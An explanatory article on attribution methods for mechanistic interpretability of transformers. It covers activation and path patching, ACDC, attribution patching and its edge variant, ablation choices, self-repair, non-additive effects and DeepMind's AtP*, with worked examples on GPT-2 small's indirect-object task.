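# Efficient and accurate attribution methods for mechanistic interpretability

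## What is an attribution score, and what problem remains open?

An attribution method gives each internal part of a neural network a score for how much it contributed to a result, such as the network's answer to a prompt or the activity of another part deeper in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use these scores mostly to narrow down which parts to examine, because a language model has thousands or millions of parts and most of them matter little for any one behaviour. Computing the exact score for one part takes one extra run of the model. Doing this for every part of a large model takes too much compute, so researchers estimate the scores instead, and the estimates can be badly off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists efficient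 and accurate attribution among the field's unsolved problems.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the computation in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's vector. Every layer adds its output to the stream and nothing else changes it, so a late layer has access to the output of every earlier one.

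The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from some token positions to others, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately; its hidden units are called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has long been the favourite of researchers in this area, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

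An activation is the value that part of the network takes on a particular prompt, which is a single number for a neuron and a vector for an attention head. A forward pass computes all the activations in order, from the tokens to the logits. A gradient gives the rate at which an output number would change with each entry of an activation. A backward pass computes the gradients for all activations together by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting at the output. It takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. Attribution uses gradients with respect to activations, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights, which attribution leaves unchanged.

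### The standard test task

Most attribution methods have had their first trial on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it as something a small model does well and a human can describe exactly. Take the prompt

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"

The right next word is "Mary", because John is the one giving. A simple procedure for finding it is to identify the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

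Attribution also needs a contrasting prompt, one that matches the original but has a different right answer:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to"

Now the answer is "John". The two prompts differ in a single token, so any difference between the model's activations on them comes from who is giving to whom. Parts of the model that detect that the text is English, or that a name should come next, do much the same thing on both prompts and get scores near zero. Neel Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* (2023) that the comparison excludes, by design, everything the prompts share. The results therefore depend largely on the choice of contrast. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supplies eight contrasts for each IOI prompt. For finding circuits, it uses one in which a third person does the giving ("Bob gave an apple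 to"), so neither name is right.

Attribution also needs a metric, a single number that measures how the model answered. For IOI it is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 small it averages 3.56 in favour of the right name. Logits work better here than the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, observe that most effects of internal changes add up in logits, whereas probability depends on logits exponentially, so it exaggerates changes near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. Taking the difference also cancels out the effect of any part of the model that raises both logits equally.

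### The exact effect of one component

The notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, fits nearly all the methods in use.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the IOI example |
|---|---|---|
| x | original prompt | "… John gave an apple to" |
| x′ | contrasting prompt | "… Mary gave an apple to" |
| a, a′ | activation of one component on x and on x′ | output of one attention head |
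| δ | a′ − a | change in that head's output |
| M | metric | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Δ | exact effect | change in M after patching that head alone |

The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here M is a function of the one activation, with the prompt fixed at x. Activation patching measures Δ with three runs of the model. The first run, on x′, stores a′. The second, on x, records the metric. The third, also on x, replaces a with a′ at the chosen component, lets all later layers recompute, and records the metric again. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and 2.0 after the patch, then Δ is −1.5, and the component was supporting the right answer. A component that works against the right answer has a positive Δ.

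Papers differ on the direction of patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the patch as above, from the contrasting run into the original one, which tests what breaks the answer. Nanda patches the other way to find activations that are enough to restore the right answer, which he considers much stronger evidence. The formula also covers his case if the two prompts are swapped. Swapping them does not just flip the sign of the scores, because the rest of the network is in a different state. For example, if two heads do the same job, breaking one may change little, while restoring one may bring back the whole answer.

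Patching requires one forward pass per component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes for one pair of prompts. Patching neurons would take far more. A faster method replaces each component's Δ with an estimate Δ̂, and the estimation error is E = Δ − Δ̂.

### Components, edges, features and circuits

A component is any internal part that can receive a score: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. An edge is the connection through which one component's output enters another component's input. Since every layer adds to a shared stream, each component has an edge to every component in later layers, and the count grows fast. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put it at 32,491 for GPT-2 small, from only 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the input. Much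 of that total comes from the heads, each of which takes in earlier outputs through three separate channels. (Two of them, the queries and keys, determine which positions a head draws on; the values carry what it moves.)

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. These items are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept. Exact measurement seems even less practical for features because there are so many of them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million.

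A circuit is a subset of components and edges proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI, and the way they found it shows that attribution can be used to answer two separate questions. They first asked which heads directly change the logits, and found three late heads that copy the right name to the output and two others that lower that name's logit. They then asked what made the copying heads pick "Mary" over "John", and found an earlier group of heads that suppress attention to the repeated name.

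We use the logit difference as M when we ask about effects on the output, and the activity of a later component when we ask what causes that activity. The mathematics is the same, but the answers can be very different, because a component can respond strongly to something in the prompt and still have almost no influence on the output.

### The problem as the 2025 review stated it

Sharkey and colleagues discussed attribution under the heading of causes. They made four criticisms and concluded that "developing efficient and accurate attribution methods thus remains an open problem."

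- Many gradient methods give only a first-order approximation. They take the slope at one point and extend it in a straight line, and where the network's response curves, the result can be poor.
- Some gradient methods produce attributions that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain, or on the process that generated the data.
- An adversary can train a model, or alter an input, so that the method yields any attribution map the adversary wants.
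- Methods that perturb the model can take it off its training distribution, into states where it behaves unusually.

These complaints do not all apply equally to internal components. Much of the evidence about adversaries and about methods that ignore the model comes from image classifiers, where the scores were for input pixels, and it is not obvious how much of it transfers to heads and features in a language model. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a dissent from Freiesleben and König, who argue that adversarial examples are too unlike real interpretability problems to discredit the maps. The first-order complaint applies directly, because the most common fast method for language models is a first-order estimate. Later in the review, when discussing how researchers find circuits, Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether that method or its improved versions are adequate.

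Another problem with the complaint about perturbation is that activation patching is itself a perturbation, and people judge the estimates against its result, Δ. Patching in a value from a real prompt is milder than setting an activation to zero, because the component does take that value on some input. But without intervention, the model may never produce that value together with the other activations in the run.

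The problem was still open in autumn 2026. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off among three kinds of tool. Interventions such as activation patching measure causal effects but need a separate run for each component. Gradients score every component in one backward pass but may miss the ones that matter. Learned masks are sets of switches trained to turn off as much of the network as possible while keeping its behaviour, but they have tended to be unstable and hard to tune. The paper proposes a new mask method to avoid this trade-off.

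### Two meanings of "accurate"

People who call an attribution method accurate may mean that its estimation error is low, so that each score lies close to the Δ that patching would give. Or they may mean that its scores pick out a faithful circuit. Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when one ablates everything outside it, that is, removes the contribution of all the rest, often by substituting activations from the contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio:

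faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(empty)) / (M(full model) − M(empty))

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reaches the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 means that it recovers nothing.

More accurate estimates of edge effects often don't produce more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges from one backward pass, with EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. On several tasks EAP-IG found clearly more faithful circuits, yet its estimation error was not consistently lower. The difference came from a small number of important edges, because errors on thousands of unimportant edges do not damage a circuit in the same way. On subject–verb agreement, for instance, EAP did not give a high score to the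 edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they had grown to 1,000 edges.

Even perfect scores would not guarantee the best circuit. In the same study, circuits built from exact effects beat both estimates on IOI, but a version of EAP-IG beat the exact scores on a category-naming task ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Exact scores can also fall short more generally because Δ measures the effect of one component while everything else stays intact, whereas a faithfulness test ablates most of the network at once. If components compensate for or depend on each other, their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect.

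Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of those effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 18% for plain attribution patching, which estimates the effects of components with one backward pass, and 55% for GIM, which alters the backpropagation rules with the aim of finding faithful circuits. GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang rightly do not conclude that GIM is a bad method, because building a circuit requires ranking the important parts near the top, and scores of the wrong size can still give a useful ranking. But such scores don't show how much a particular head matters.

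Arora and colleagues take this furthest. They train the scores so that the model keeps its behaviour when only the top-ranked components stay active, at every circuit size from very small to nearly complete. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them would change nothing, and measuring how far each one lies from Δ makes little sense.

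## Is measuring each component exactly the right standard?

Activation patching measures Δ exactly, so Δ is a sound reference for checking a fast estimate of the same quantity. Δ is less reliable as a measure of how much the component matters, because it varies with the experimenter's choices and can be zero for a component that contributes half of the effect if another component can compensate.

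### Patching components and patching paths

To map a behaviour, researchers repeat the patch for every component and look for large effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023) did this for the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran the model on prompts with the giver's name swapped, restored one head at a time to its value on the original prompt, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. All the heads they found belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues had published, but they missed two of the three heads that copy the right name to the output.

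A sweep also can't show how an effect travels, because every later component receives the change. Path patching limits the change to one receiver. The procedure of Wang and colleagues has three steps:

1. Run the model on x and on x′ and store the activations.
2. Run it on x with the sending head set to its x′ value and all other heads frozen at their x values. MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Record the value that the receiver would have taken.
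3. Run it on x again with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything later recompute, and read the metric.

The MLP layers recompute in step 2, so the measured path includes indirect routes through them. Edge patching is stricter because it changes only what the receiver gets directly from the sender. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located.

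Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of what path patching adds to component patching. Component A might influence C only through B, or it might influence C directly while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Path patching distinguishes these two cases, which look the same under component patching.

### What exact measurement costs

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the compute needed for exact patching grows in proportion to both the number of components and the number of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. Measuring all 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons takes 459,776 patched forward passes for a single prompt.

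A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ for a 20-token prompt. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the sweep in about 25 minutes, which is manageable for one prompt. A hundred prompts would take about 41 hours, and patching each of the 20 positions separately for those prompts would take 34 days. Measuring edges as well would take even longer. The counting rule that gives 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small gives between 0.8 and 1.6 million in this model, depending on how one counts the keys and values that groups of heads share.

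Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the exact search over edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the full network and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries to remove the incoming edges one by one, by replacing what the edge carries with its value on the contrasting prompt. It then checks how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using a standard measure of distance between distributions, the KL divergence. If H is the current subnetwork and H_new is H without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

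KL(full, H_new) − KL(full, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

On one task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. A run on 50 IOI prompts took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, without separating the heads' queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Llama-3.1-8B has about 47 times as many edges, again without separating queries, keys and values, and 65 times as many weights. If the time for the 8-minute run scaled in proportion to both, it would take over two weeks.

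ACDC tests each edge with all the earlier removals in place, instead of measuring Δ for each edge. This partly accounts for joint effects but makes the result depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order mattered on one of their tasks. ACDC also tended to miss the IOI heads that work against the right answer. It recovered them only at a very low threshold, along with several heads that were not in the published circuit.

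### Different set-ups give different exact effects

The choice of contrasting prompt can determine which components patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the opening clause instead of the giver's name, almost every variant of patching found all three copying heads. They also compared swapping words with adding random noise to the key tokens' vectors, another common way to create a contrast. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in another landmark.

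The choice of metric also affects which components are detected. One IOI head, the tenth in layer 11, lowers the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected it with the logit difference but not with probability, because the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on the contrasting prompt, and no patch could lower it by more than that. The cut-off for detection was a fall of 0.027, and this head caused a fall of 0.022. The logit difference can also mislead. On the contrasting prompt the model favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

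Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several replacement values for ablated components on IOI in GPT-2 small. They also proposed optimal ablation, which sets a component to the constant that raises the loss least, averaged over the task's prompts. The loss is measured against the full model's own predictions.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this ablation's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
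|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | value on a random prompt from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | value on a matched contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | the least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as ablation with the optimal constant. Both methods replace the component's output with a constant, so both remove everything it carried about the prompt. The extra damage must come from the replacement value, which gives the later layers misleading input. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation is supposed to measure. By their figures, spoofing accounts for most of the effect that zero, mean and resample ablation measure. The optimal constant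 avoids much of it, but finding that constant requires gradient descent, which takes more compute than a patch.

These choices also affect the scores of whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in how to ablate and finds that seven well-known studies each combined them differently. The published IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference under the original method. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they replaced means with resampled values or ablated at every token position. Scores were much higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first.

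Two ablation methods can disagree about whether a circuit needs an edge without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from short programs, where researchers know the true mechanism. One program outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge in its transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the circuit works without the edge, whereas zeroing destroys the information, so the circuit needs the edge. The answer depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to fail on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation as the search.

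### The off-distribution objection

Spoofing is one form of a more general objection, that a patched run shows how the model behaves in states it never reaches by itself. Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this for noise. On ordinary IOI prompts, the copying heads place 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise added to the giver's name, they place 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that suppress attention to the repeated name recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping a name, but only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

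The usual reply is to patch only with values from a real, closely matched prompt, and for single components this seems to work well. Li and Janson found that counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than the optimal constant, so little of the damage can come from spoofing. The reply is weaker when many components change at once. For whole circuits, Li and Janson found that optimal constants did much less damage than counterfactual values, even though a constant removes at least as much information. So the objection counts more against tests of faithfulness, which ablate most of the network, than against Δ. It is also stronger for behaviours that lack a natural matched prompt. In an open-ended conversation, for example, it is much less clear what to swap than in a prompt with two names.

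### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose two components, A and B, feed a mechanism, and the model's logit difference is 2 when the mechanism works and 0 when it fails. The mechanism needs at least one of the components in the OR case and both in the AND case.

| Patch | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting value into the original run: A alone | 0 | −2 |
| B alone | 0 | −2 |
| A and B together | −2 | −2 |
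| Original value into the contrasting run: A alone | +2 | 0 |
| B alone | +2 | 0 |
| A and B together | +2 | +2 |

When we patch into the original run, both components in the OR case have an exact effect of zero, although patching the pair destroys the answer. In the AND case, the single effects add up to −4, twice the joint effect. If we reverse the direction of patching, both OR components have an effect and neither AND component does. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the right direction depends on the structure of the circuit. A researcher who doesn't know the structure can patch in both directions, which takes twice the compute.

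ACDC also has trouble with OR gates. It removes the first input because the second is enough to preserve the output, and then keeps the second because removing both would change the output. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer with an OR gate, where ACDC found only one of the two inputs.

The standard way to divide up a joint effect is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a coalition earns. Patch the components one after another, note how much each adds to the total effect when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders. In the OR case, if A goes first it adds 0 and B then adds −2. If B goes first, B adds 0 and A adds −2. Each component therefore gets (0 − 2)/2 = −1, and the two scores add up to the joint effect. With n components, the value for component i is

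φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of components that leave out i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the change in the metric after patching everything in S.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of components, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Sampling random orders takes less compute, but each order still takes as much as a full sweep. For the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, 100 orders would take 46 million forward passes per prompt. In a typical pass, about half the network would carry values from one prompt and half from the other, so the off-distribution objection would apply. Shapley values also can't distinguish two components that can substitute for each other from two that are both indispensable. In the AND case, whichever component goes first adds −2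 and the other adds 0, so both again get −1.

Restoring several components together can have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. They got these figures by corrupting inputs with noise and measuring probability, the two choices they advise against, but with other combinations of corruption method and metric, the joint peak was still typically at least 20% higher than the sum.

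Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested pairs of heads directly with the contrast

T = M(both patched) − M(only A patched) − M(only B patched) + M(neither patched)

T is zero if the two effects add up. In the toy example it is −2 for OR and +2 for AND, so unlike the Shapley value it distinguishes them. Kadu and colleagues measured T in GPT-2 small for the IOI heads that suppress attention to the repeated name, paired with the copying heads. The effects were close to additive. In the median run, changing the first head altered the effect of the second by 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. But they held the copying head's output at chosen values throughout, so the result covers only how the rest of the model combines the two outputs. It excludes the main way the suppressing heads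 are thought to act, which is by changing where the copying heads attend. Testing every pair would also take a lot of compute, since the heads of Llama-3.1-8B alone form 523,776 pairs.

### Self-repair

Some components take over only when another fails. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name when the usual copying heads are ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason to learn backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves about 30% for patching to detect.

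Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the fraction repaired varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

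Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final normalization, which most analyses treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division scales up everything that remains, including the evidence for the right answer. Repair can therefore occur even when the removed head is in the last layer, with no head or MLP layer after it. The softmax that sets attention weights can hide effects in a related way. How often the rescaling contributes to repair also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the rescaling went in the repairing direction 91% of the time under resample ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

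Similar compensation also occurs when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exact reversal. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2, the model researchers use most to test attribution methods, is one of the two families without this pattern, so tests on it may understate how much later layers offset a patch in other models.

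None of this makes Δ wrong. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when we remove the head, both numbers are correct. The head's contribution in an ordinary run is 0.5, and the effect of removing it is 0.2. But if we judge a fast method against patching, a score of 0.5 for this head counts as an error of 0.3, even if we wanted to explain the ordinary run.

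## How does one backward pass replace thousands of interventions, and when does it fail?

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once by assuming that the metric changes linearly with each activation. This assumption holds well when a patch changes an activation only a little, or when the later layers are almost linear. But if the response is flat near the starting activation and steep closer to the patched one, attribution patching can miss an important component almost completely.

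### From the exact effect to a gradient

The exact effect of a component is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates M near a by its value and its slope there:

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the attribution patching estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The dot means we multiply each entry of the gradient ∇M(a) by the matching entry of δ and add up the products. If a head's output had only two entries, with gradient (0.5, −1) and change (−2, 0.3), its score would be −1 − 0.3 = −1.3.

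The procedure that Nanda proposed has three steps:

1. Run the model on x′ and store every activation. This gives a′ for all components.
2. Run it on x and store every activation. This gives a, and therefore δ.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric on x. This gives the gradient for all components.

Exact patching needs a new run for each component because each patch changes the model's state and the later layers must be recomputed. Attribution patching avoids these runs by using gradients from the ordinary run on x. The gradient at a component includes a linear approximation of how all later layers would respond, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes along every path from the component to the output and adds up the results. Backpropagation also avoids repeating work by using the gradients at layer 10 to compute those at layer 9.

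After the three passes, each score takes only some subtraction, multiplication and addition. The whole method uses about as much compute as four forward passes, however many components there are. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Linear scores can also be added within a layer. The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the score of a head in layer 7 already includes whatever part of its effect passes through layer 8. Adding the layer 8 scores would count that part twice.

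### Scoring edges, and the comparison with ACDC

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and named the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the score is

Δ̂(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where u and u′ are what the sender writes to the residual stream on the two prompts. The receiver's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so a small change to that input has the same effect on the metric whichever sender it came from. One gradient per receiver therefore serves all of its incoming edges, and the same three passes are enough for every edge in the model.

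The multiplications add up in larger models because the number of sender–receiver pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that the multiplications already take more compute than the passes in Pythia-2.8B, even if each MLP layer counts as a single component.

To find a circuit, EAP averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, the exact search that removes edges one at a time, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than (completing "from 1517 to 15" with a later year) and Docstring (in which a four-layer model fills in the documentation of a Python function). For each method, they varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the known circuit it found against the share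 of other edges it wrongly included. Measured by the area under this curve, EAP did best on IOI, on Greater-Than and on average, while ACDC did better on Docstring when it used the KL divergence as its metric.

EAP can't use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs as its metric. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so the unpatched run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which would make every score zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

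EAP won even though its estimates were inaccurate. On Docstring, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the edges' exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The worst overestimates were for edges from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the start of the residual stream. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one such edge from its original value to its contrasting value, the metric rose and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. They suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is a strange input for the model, since it doesn't correspond to any real token.

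At least two explanations could reconcile EAP's poor estimates with its good circuits. First, a circuit depends on getting a small number of edges with large effects into the top of the ranking, as Hanna and colleagues later found when they compared EAP with EAP-IG. Second, the benchmark may be misleading, because it scores methods by their agreement with hand-made circuits that Syed and colleagues consider imperfect. Their advice applies under either explanation. They recommend using EAP to shrink the network and then ACDC to refine it, because on Docstring, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

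### What a flat slope does

The errors can be large even for a function of one variable, such as M(a) = 10·sigmoid(a), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). M rises from 0 to 10, steeply around a = 0 and hardly at all when a is below about −5 or above about 5. Suppose the activation a is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one.

| a | a′ | Exact effect | Gradient at a | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
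| 6 | 0 | −4.98 | 0.025 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 6 | +4.98 | 2.5 | +15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.22 | 2.35 | −1.18 |

In the first row, patching halves the metric, from 9.98 to 5, but attribution patching captures only 3% of the effect because the curve is almost flat at 6 and the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep part further down. If we swap the prompts, as in the second row, the estimate is three times too large and implies a metric of 20, although the function never exceeds 10. In the third row, the activation moves only a short distance along a fairly straight part of the curve, so the error is only 4%.

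Underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates. If a researcher uses the scores to decide which components to patch exactly, an overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an important component with a score near zero is never patched. Nanda and Kramár et al. therefore both worry mainly about these false negatives.

### Saturated attention

The sigmoid example is close to what happens inside an attention head. The head computes a score for each earlier position from the current position's query and that earlier position's key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If we change one key and hold the others fixed, the weight on that position is a sigmoid of its score. A head that puts 99.8% of its attention on one name is on the flat part of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero. If the contrasting prompt would lower that weight to 50%, the gradient estimate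 would miss almost all of the drop.

Kramár and colleagues found this in the open model Pythia-12B. They gave it the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" (in a slightly different layout) and patched in activations from the same prompt with "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona". Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot.

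MLP neurons have flat regions too, because their activation functions barely respond to strongly negative inputs. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by estimating the effect of patching a neuron just after its activation function instead of just before it. The exact effect is the same at both points, but the estimate is better at the later point because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the function. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the activation function.

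### Normalisation layers

The rescaling that precedes the logits also precedes every layer, and it keeps only the direction of the residual stream. The gradient through it therefore has no component along the stream, since a tiny change in that direction only changes the vector's length. A tiny change at right angles to the stream passes through as if the rescaling were linear.

This rarely matters for a single head, because its output is a small part of the stream and, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, is likely to be nearly at right angles to the rest. But the estimate can fail badly when a patch replaces the whole stream. If a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the normalised vector flips, but the gradient method predicts no effect because the change lies along the original direction. Nanda expected patches to the stream near the last layer to be almost perfectly linear,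 but found that normalisation made the estimates very poor.

One remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass, which gives the exact answer in the example above. Kramár and colleagues worked out when this should help in a toy model that consists only of the normalisation step. Freezing the factor gives a smaller error when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some unusual cases, but it often gives a larger error when they are closer. For instance, if (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.1), the error is 0.01 with the ordinary gradient and 0.09 with the frozen factor. Freezing therefore looks sensible for whole-stream patches but not for heads and neurons, though they did not test this geometric argument on a language model.

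### Positive and negative paths that cancel

A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs, for example because of self-repair. Suppose a head's direct effect is −3 and later layers offset it by +2.8, so its exact effect is −0.2. If the estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 7%, it comes to −3 + 2.996 = −0.004, which is fifty times too small.

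Effects can also cancel across prompts when a component raises the metric on some and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both prevent this by taking the absolute value of the effect for each prompt pair before averaging.

Compensation can also make a score too high. The backup heads in the IOI circuit compensate mostly by shifting their attention, which a straight-line estimate may fail to predict. The estimate can then give a main copying head a large score even though patching that head changes little. Nanda regards this as partly an advantage, because the score, though wrong as an estimate of Δ, helps identify a head that contributes to the output in the ordinary run.

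### AtP\* and its repairs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed saturation and cancellation in a modified method called AtP\*. They intended it as a filter that ranks all the components, which the researcher then patches exactly, starting from the top. Fine-grained work on large models requires such a filter. On a 1,024-token prompt, for example, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to score.

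The repair for saturation applies to queries and keys. It computes exactly how the patch would change the head's attention weights w, and uses the gradient only from there on:

Δ̂ = (w_patched − w) · ∂M/∂w

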